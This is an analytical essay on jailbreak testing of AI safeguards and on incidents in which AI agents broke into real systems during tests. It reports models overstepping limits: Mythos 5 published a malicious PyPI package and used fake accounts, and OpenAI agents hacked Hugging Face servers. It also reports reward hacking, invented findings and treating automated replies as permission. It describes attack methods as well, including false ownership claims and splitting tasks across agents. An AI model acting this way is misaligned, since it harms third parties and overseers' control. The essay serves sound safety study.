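Before Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bug bounty on the model's classifiers, paying outsiders for the weaknesses they reported. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. Other outside organisations also failed to find one for long agentic tasks in computer security, although UK AISI "made progress towards one" in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic puts total testing time at thousands of hours, including work by the US government and Anthropic's own staff. As of June 30, the company knew of no universal jailbreak.

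In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. The training data for the cybersecurity classifiers emphasised long tasks, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) identifies as the main route to widespread abuse. When the company ran an exploit-writing benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. The classifiers therefore have many chances to intervene in a long attack, but a short one might finish before they do.

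The 3/n rule for tests with no successes has an equivalent for hours. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the probability of finding none in T hours is

e^(−λT).

Setting this to 5 per cent gives a λ of about 3/T. After 1,000 hours without a success, we can be 95 per cent confident that testers of this kind would need more than about 333 hours per jailbreak on average, but not that they would need 1,000.

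Even so, it suggests a large improvement. If Fable 5 were as easy to break as the system that took UK AISI's expert seven hours, testers ten times slower than that expert would have found about 14 jailbreaks in the bounty's 1,000 hours. The chance of their finding none would be less than one in a million, and it would reach 5 per cent only if they were nearly 50 times slower than the expert. The comparison is rough because the institute's figure is for biology, while the bounty covered computer security.

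Anthropic does not expect the safeguards to hold forever. It aims to make the remaining jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. For this purpose, it now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. An attack that takes hundreds of hours leaves far more traces in those records than one that takes 10 minutes.

### What an hour of testing is worth

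The calculation treats every hour alike, but most of a bounty's hours may come from people with little chance of success. If only 50 of the 1,000 hours came from experts who could find a universal jailbreak, the same rule shows only that such experts need more than about 17 hours on average. UK AISI's quick progress on Fable 5 suggests that its team's hours were much more productive than a typical participant's.

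How the hours are divided also matters, because attackers learn as they work and their chance of success changes over time. Suppose a jailbreak takes one skilled person 40 hours to develop. A hundred people working alone for ten hours each would not find it, but ten people working for a hundred hours each might, and both tests would be reported as 1,000 hours. In the week-long public trial of Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, nobody passed every question until the last two days.

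Pay affects how long testers keep looking for a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced rewards of up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tester who values an hour at $100 and expects a one in five chance of winning the full amount has reason to spend only about 50 hours. A bounty of that size is therefore a poor test of attacks that take months to develop. Criminals who expect to earn more from a cyberattack than the bounty pays have reason to keep trying for longer.

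Testers may have more or less access than real attackers. Contest participants, for example, could see at once whether an attack had worked. UK AISI's automated attack on earlier classifiers relied on accounts that were exempt from bans. A bounty that applied the usual bans would probably have missed that attack, but it would have been a more realistic test of what an ordinary customer can do.

Finally, the result depends on what counts as success. Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as one that lets a user interact with the model "as if its safeguards were not present". Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as a technique that reliably produces forbidden answers "regardless of the input prompt". A jailbreak that unlocked half of all forbidden tasks could be very useful to a criminal without meeting either definition.

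Some of these problems disappear when one team tests several models in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compares the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, and as little as $24 in Grok's weakest subject. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the team ran, and the team estimates that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. A new method could change these figures, but the difference between developers is too large to dismiss.

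### Different verdicts on Fable 5

In June 2026, while Anthropic was reporting no universal jailbreaks of Fable 5, another bounty programme had already collected 11 jailbreaks of the model. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines* explains that the programme tests each new model against every technique that has worked before and counts those that still work. A technique can still work without being universal. The count shows that Fable 5 had many weaknesses, but not how much harm an attacker could do with any of them.

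A company working with Anthropic got a very different result when it sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, whether they were asked plainly or with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. This test covered only computer security, one of the few subjects that Fable 5's new classifiers cover. Anthropic deliberately excludes fraud and scams, among other things, from its cybersecurity classifiers. A tester who chose those subjects would face weaker protection, as UK AISI did when it turned from biology to other harms.

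Testers can also disagree about what an answer proves. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5. The company said that some of his examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The first mistake is easy to make because Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The second objection uses a different standard of success, since an answer can break the developer's rules without giving an attacker anything new.

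Anthropic was judging its own product in that case and had a strong interest in the outcome. It also disagreed with US officials about the jailbreak that led to the export controls. Two weeks later, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described its severity as still contested. Hours spent looking for universal jailbreaks can't settle such disputes, which are about how much damage a narrow jailbreak can do.

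### Gaps in the outside testing

UK AISI's published times cover models released up to October 2025, and it announced no second edition of the trends report on its blog in the ten months after the first. The 1,000 hours on Fable 5 are more recent, but that figure doesn't apply to its successors. In Franco's tests, one-shot persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on Fable 5, so a newer version can be weaker against some attacks.

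The institute may also have lost early access to some models. Citing the *Financial Times*, Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in early September without giving it to the institute first, and that this had not happened before. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that the institute continues to work with Anthropic. The institute's research page listed no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 by late November. That is consistent with the story but doesn't prove it, because developers sometimes publish the institute's findings in their own documents.

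The release also came during a pause in the institute's riskiest work. In August, the institute reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute then stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most evaluation activity around October 1. The pause may not explain the missing test, since Jones reports that the institute tested OpenAI's Astra model at about the same time.

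Mythos 5.1 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1 and went only to selected US organisations, so a test of it would mainly have measured what the underlying model can do. To extend the trend in how long experts need to break the safeguards, the institute would need to attack Fable 5.1 or a later public version with its classifiers running, and publish how long the attack took.

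## Attacks on deployed systems

Contest organisers know how many attacks people attempted and how many failed, but nobody knows this about real attacks. A company that investigates misuse can describe what some attackers did and whether it worked, which is good evidence about the methods people use. It can't calculate the success rate, because some attacks go undetected and people who give up after a refusal rarely leave anything worth investigating.

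The resulting bias can be large. Let s be the true share of attacks that succeed, and suppose that a successful attack is k times as likely as a failed one to end up in a report. The share of reported attacks that succeeded is then

ks / (ks + 1 − s).

If one attack in a hundred succeeds and successful attacks are 100 times as likely to be reported as blocked ones, about half of the reported attacks are successes. Reports can also understate the success rate, because a developer always knows about the attacks it blocked. If half of all attacks succeed and successful attacks are one tenth as likely to be reported as blocked ones, successes make up about 9 per cent of the reports.

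### Prompt logs that attackers left exposed

AI coding tools often store a record of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published a study of such records from people who had used Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini for hacking, fraud and related work. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Nick Biasini of Talos in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

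Talos found no sophisticated encoding and little other technical trickery. Users often claimed that they owned the target or had permission to test it, and the model went ahead without asking for proof. Others split a project over several sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful, a method that Glukhov and colleagues described in theory. The operators of one toolkit, Hephaestus, divided each intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the whole objective. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in South-East Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected.

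In one log, a man planning a mass mailing asked a model whether it was legal. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with his company, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When he replied that they were former users of his own website, the model dropped its objection, even though the names of his datasets pointed to other companies. It suggested that the names were only internal labels, though he had not said so. His claim about the recipients deserved some weight, but the model should have weighed it against the evidence it had just been discussing.

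Models did refuse some requests. In a set of 64 sessions, one model declined to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and refused to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, the same user got help with attacks on logins just by briefly claiming ownership. One of these attacks tried about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked. Another model stopped helping with a tool for flooding networks with traffic only after delivering a working version to someone who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

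A refusal may also just send the attacker to another model. One user spent a long time trying to persuade a hosted model to look for flaws in other people's apps, then switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work. His agent copied a database with records of more than 1,300 people. In such a case, a hosted model's safeguards prevent harm only to the extent that the replacement is less capable.

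Talos describes about eleven cases from a collection it calls "significant", but it doesn't say how many logs or people the collection includes. Not all of the cases test the safeguards. One operator scanned 9,180 hosts and collected files from 54 systems, but Talos recovered his tools and standing instructions without any conversations, so it's unclear whether the model refused any requests. In a cryptocurrency-mining case, the recovered conversations don't connect the AI to the mining. At least one person appeared to be a legitimate researcher. The collection also leaves out people careful enough to protect their files, who may also be better at getting past safeguards.

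Talos concludes that the safeguards "did not provide much protection". The logs support this for the people in the sample, and they show that a real attacker may not need automated searches like those researchers use. They don't show how often such simple methods work, or how well they would work against the stronger classifiers that protect a few models on a few subjects. Biasini told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but he also thought the models were in a difficult position because many people do the same work legally for a living.

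Some attackers appeared to use stolen company accounts and access tokens. If a developer detects misuse and closes such an account, this barely hinders the attacker and may cut off an honest customer. Experienced hackers gained much more from AI than novices, whose tools worked but did little. If that is generally true, safeguards that mainly stop novices will prevent less harm than one would expect from the number of people they stop.

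### A state-linked espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

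The operators had built software that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences. Refusal training failed because the operators deceived the model about the purpose of the tasks and never gave it the whole plan. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack.

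Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure the next day.) The company spent ten days mapping the operation and closed accounts as it found them. Monitoring across many requests caught a campaign that Claude had not flagged from individual requests, but only after the group had broken into some of its targets. Anthropic then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

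Outside experts questioned the account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as the attackers' tools or server addresses. Other organisations use these to check whether the same group has attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that the attackers used standard techniques that defenders can already detect. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately.

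Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked which tasks the AI had actually sped up and how often people had to step in. Klein said that building the software was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, though he thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the AI. These critics mainly question how much Claude added, not whether the group got past its safeguards.

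The small number of successful intrusions is also weak evidence of how well the safeguards worked. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting passwords that didn't work, and Murray suggests this may explain the low success rate. The targets' own defences may also have stopped some attacks.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use an American company's model, where detection was likely, when it could have used a private one. She suggested that the group wanted people to notice. If she is right, the case is poor evidence of how well Anthropic can detect an attacker who is trying to hide.

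Developers also depend on monitoring to stop distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, cites reports on distillation that Google and Anthropic published in February 2026. Each request can be ordinary, so the main model has no reason to refuse. Distillation is harmful because the rival collects so many answers and because the copy may have none of the original's safeguards. Anthropic has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude this way. When Fable 5's classifiers suspect one, a weaker model answers instead, so the rival can still collect answers but learns less from them. Anthropic's description of this safeguard doesn't include a detection rate.

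### The design of Fable 5's safeguards

Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the company released the first of them only to selected organisations that defend important software, through Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released the next generation as two models, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation.

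Cybersecurity requests are hard to screen because many are dual use, meaning the same help is useful for attack and defence. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
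| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The blocks in the last two rows form the safety margin, which Anthropic made larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection even when a jailbreak partly works. Suppose a hypothetical classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, every harmful request scores at least 60, and the system blocks anything that scores 30 or more. A jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 points unlocks only harmless requests, those that would have scored between 30 and 50. One that lowers every score by 40 points also unlocks some harmful requests. The margin would not help against a jailbreak that makes a harmful request look entirely ordinary.

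A large margin would make a product very annoying if every block ended in a refusal. Fable 5's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 avoids this, and it also changes where the boundary should be. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, H the extra harm from having Fable 5 answer it instead of the weaker model, and C the loss to an honest user whose request is blocked. Blocking is the better choice when qH is greater than (1 − q)C, which means

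q > C / (C + H).

Suppose answering a harmful request does 1,000 units of harm (H), and refusing an honest user does 1 unit. The system should then refuse requests with more than about a 0.1 per cent chance of being harmful. If it can give a weaker answer instead of refusing, and this does an honest user only 0.2 units of harm, it should give the weaker answer to requests with more than about a 0.02 per cent chance of being harmful. A developer that offers this fallback can therefore justify a stricter classifier.

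Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a fallback, but the rate varied widely between users. A biologist would have triggered one on almost every question. Fable 5 notifies users when a fallback occurs. Honest customers need to know which model answered them, but an attacker can learn from the notice that a classifier has reacted. McKenzie and colleagues advised developers to hide signals of that kind.

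Anthropic gives vetted users access with fewer safeguards. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, and the company planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Vetting addresses the weakness Talos found, because the developer checks who users are instead of relying on what they tell the model. But it assumes that only vetted users can use the account, and some of the attackers in the Talos logs were apparently using stolen company accounts.

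### Export controls and withdrawal

Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on an unrelated call with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

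A letter from the Commerce Department followed that afternoon. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

The government has explained little of its reasoning in public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, even after Anthropic argued that other models could do the same. They reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. David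 Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but said it should be easy to resolve.

The concern had some basis. Anthropic itself had treated models of this class as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so any evidence of a way around them mattered. But the decision is weak evidence of how severe the jailbreak was. The administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months over military use of Claude, and the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

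Anthropic disputed both the facts and the standard for recalling a model. It had never promised to stop every jailbreak, and it argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. That is probably right on present evidence, since testers have found a way past the safeguards of nearly every leading model, but whether this jailbreak was minor is a separate question.

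### What the Amazon researchers had found

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who created bug bounties for Microsoft and the Pentagon and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security problems but fixed it when asked to. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

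Moussouris argues that this was not a jailbreak. Defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and she thinks a developer can't remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the order, though Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not read the Amazon report.

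Anthropic has described the finding in different ways. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the company told officials the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30, Anthropic was calling it a way to bypass the safeguards, and said that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That code and Moussouris's test scripts may be much the same. To test whether a repair works, a programmer often has to try to trigger the flaw, and the same test run on the unrepaired program demonstrates the attack.

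Whether this counts as a jailbreak depends on which boundary one uses. The researchers got past the boundary that Fable 5 enforced, since it refused a direct request and then gave much the same help when they asked differently. But Anthropic places this help inside the safety margin, among the tasks it blocks only as a precaution, so by that standard the researchers didn't reach anything the safeguards mainly exist to prevent.

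Anthropic supported its view by giving the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. An attacker would therefore have gained almost nothing from these answers.

Weaker models could find every flaw in the Amazon test, so the test couldn't reveal an ability that only Fable 5 has. It leaves open the more important question of whether the technique would have worked on code with an unknown flaw that other models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Fable 5, and it intends the classifiers to block searches for such flaws, but its account doesn't include a test on harder code.

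### The new classifier and its cost

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

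The 99 per cent figure covers one technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to catch, so it is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform against adaptive attacks. But Anthropic trained and released the new classifier in less than three weeks, which shows how quickly a developer can repair a known weakness in a hosted model.

The repair made the classifier flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replies that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. She adds that attackers can use open-weight or foreign models, while most defenders will never qualify for Mythos 5. Cisco Talos also warns that safeguards can slow defenders down. It cites a breach in July 2026 during which a hosted model refused to analyse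 forensic data for Hugging Face, delaying the company's response.

Moussouris's argument is persuasive for flaws that many models can find, because blocking Fable 5 then hinders defenders and barely affects attackers. It is less persuasive for flaws that only Fable 5 can find, because attackers can't get that help elsewhere. Anthropic's categories make the same distinction, but a classifier can't easily apply it. Someone who asks a model to check a program usually doesn't know what flaws it contains, so the request reveals little about how hard those flaws are to find.

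In biology, Anthropic moved the boundary the other way. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons topics was enough. In one test, Mythos models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell better than specialised protein models did. Doctors use that virus to deliver gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

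On August 7, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that, in its tests, reduced how often biology requests fell back to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for research.

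A drop in fallbacks could mean the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive. Anthropic's detailed rewrite of the constitution suggests better accuracy. But the company published no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether the change also let more dangerous requests through.

### Scoring a jailbreak's severity

The two sides in June had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is developing one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four ratings, for capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability, add up to a provisional level. Adding them makes sense if they work roughly like logarithms, because adding logarithms multiplies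 the underlying quantities. A jailbreak that is ten times as useful and works on ten times as many targets could then be a hundred times as serious. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" and doesn't give an exact conversion.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other ratings. Reviewers can raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix the weakness.

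If Anthropic is right that the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing beyond what weaker models offer, the technique would score CJS-0, even though it was simple to use and newspapers had described it. If it let attackers find flaws that no other model can find, it would score high on capability gain and probably on ease and discoverability too. Using the scale would have focused the June argument on whether the technique added capability, which both sides could test, but they would still have had to agree on the answer.

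When several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one model adds little to what the others already provide. If each company measures severity against existing tools, they could all rate their own jailbreaks as minor while attackers have plenty of dangerous help. Each rating would be accurate for that jailbreak alone, but it wouldn't measure the harm that the companies' weak safeguards allow together.

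## Cases in which the guarded model was the goal-directed agent

When an outsider asks a model for forbidden help, the model either grants the request or declines it, and refusal training acts on that decision. An agent that is already working on a task may never receive a harmful request, but it may think of a harmful step itself, such as breaking into a server to achieve something its user wants. Refusal training then protects only by making the agent less likely to propose that step or more likely to abandon it.

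When refusal training fails to stop an outsider, the outsider has found an input that the training didn't cover. The training can also fail without an attacker, when the model's trained restraint is weaker than its trained tendency to finish the task. Developers train both into the same network.

A simplified calculation shows when reinforcement learning can work against restraint. Suppose success earns a reward of 1. An agent that keeps to its limits succeeds with probability s, and one that breaks them succeeds with probability b. The developer's checks catch a violation with probability d and subtract a penalty c. On average, training rewards breaking the limits whenever

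b − dc > s.

The agent gains little by leaving the intended route if that route usually works, because s is high. If the task has no intended solution, s is zero, and even a 10 per cent chance of succeeding by a forbidden route is better for the agent than giving up, unless dc is at least 0.1.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks make up 22 per cent of the benchmark, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason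 for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

The agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, and no human attacker directed them. Between July 10 and July 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the benchmark.

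OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. One agent had to re-create a program it could query but was not supposed to open. It got access to the original, copied it and earned the reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed out-of-bounds infrastructure more and more often. OpenAI tries to repair training tasks that have no proper solution, but it can't find them all in runs of this size.

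### Claude Mythos 5 and real targets

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. They were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

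In the most serious of the four cases, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. If that was an honest mistake, better evidence should have corrected it. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and added clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

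Other Claude models failed differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was within the scope of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to proceed. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that its target was real, but continued in most reruns.

UK AISI found a similar case in its own tests that July. Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a project run by a developer unconnected to the exercise, and it created fake accounts to press for approval. Nobody approved the code, and the institute found no real harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment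 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

The institute then tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had known that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, simulated the situation just before the model submitted its code and added this information to the model's summary of its earlier work. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When they added a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

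Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked under conditions where they said an attack would do real harm. The size of this gap between answers and conduct depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

This is strong evidence that a model can pass a test of its safeguards and still fail when it acts as an agent. Mythos 5 would have given the right answers to a developer who tested it with questions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not check this without details of the training.

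Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested an explicit rule in another simulation, reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The rule cut the model's out-of-scope attacks from 26 of 50 samples to 4 of 49, in scenarios chosen because Astra had misbehaved most in them. In its July tests, the institute had not told the models to avoid deceiving people. Cyber Daily quotes its explanation that the need for such instructions had not been clear for models with alignment training.

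Astra also sometimes treated a rule about permission as a formality. In the same scenarios, it asked its operator to approve a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. Each time, it received only an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It took that message as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after writing that the message was probably automatic.

### What the switched-off safeguards leave open

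OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI had switched off the cybersecurity classifiers in these tests to measure what the models could do. OpenAI had also reduced the models' refusals on hacking tasks and left out its usual system prompt (the standing instructions that come with a product) and auto-review. The incidents therefore can't show how often a customer's agent would do the same, or that the classifiers would have failed.

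The incidents show that the restraint left in the models wasn't enough. A model has to write attacks to take a hacking test, so reducing its refusals was reasonable, but that didn't authorise it to attack an outside company. Reducing refusals may also have weakened the model's restraint about whom to attack, but the Hugging Face incident doesn't provide enough evidence to separate this effect from the model's greater willingness to write attacks. This limitation applies only partly to the Claude incidents, because Mythos 5 continued even when there was strong evidence that the victim was real.

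OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that its normal set-up would have made a large difference. The system prompt and the software that runs its commercial agents reduced attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure more than a hundredfold, without any retraining of the model. But a developer may run agents many thousands of times, so some failures could still occur at the lower rate.

Both companies also applied their safeguards to records of the incidents. OpenAI's auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it checked. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents and Auto Mode's would have blocked two. These tests were static. The agents in the records had never been blocked, so the results don't show what they would have tried after a block. In a test reported in October 2026, production classifiers that check agents' actions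 failed to block over half of an adversarial agent's attempts.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss an attack when that reasoning is mistaken. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because it relied on Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking actions as they happen did reliably catch such behaviour in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that stops a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

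### Restrictions treated as obstacles

The same pattern appears when much less is at stake. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company sorts the cases into four categories: running commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in a web-reading tool.

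Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The low severity of these cases depended partly on what each restriction protected. A model that treats a restriction as an obstacle may do much more harm on another website.

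### Better training or awareness of being tested

Claude models released after Mythos 5 have behaved better in simulations of these incidents. In Anthropic's version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. In UK AISI's experiment, the later Opus 5.5 never attacked. Anthropic and UK AISI explain the improvement differently.

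Anthropic hypothesizes that better training caused it. The company found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It measured this on an evaluation it had kept out of training. This result is better evidence than a comparison of successive models, which differ in many ways. However, Anthropic found no single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, which had not become more common during that model's reinforcement learning.

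The institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 raised the possibility of an alignment test more often in its reasoning, and that models that do so generally don't attack. They think this may explain part of the improvement. Anthropic is also cautious about its results. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

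The dispute matters because awareness can change a measured rate while conduct in real use stays the same. Let w be the share of test runs in which the model acts on the belief that someone is testing its conduct. If it misbehaves at rate a in those runs and at rate u in the rest, the test measures

wa + (1 − w)u.

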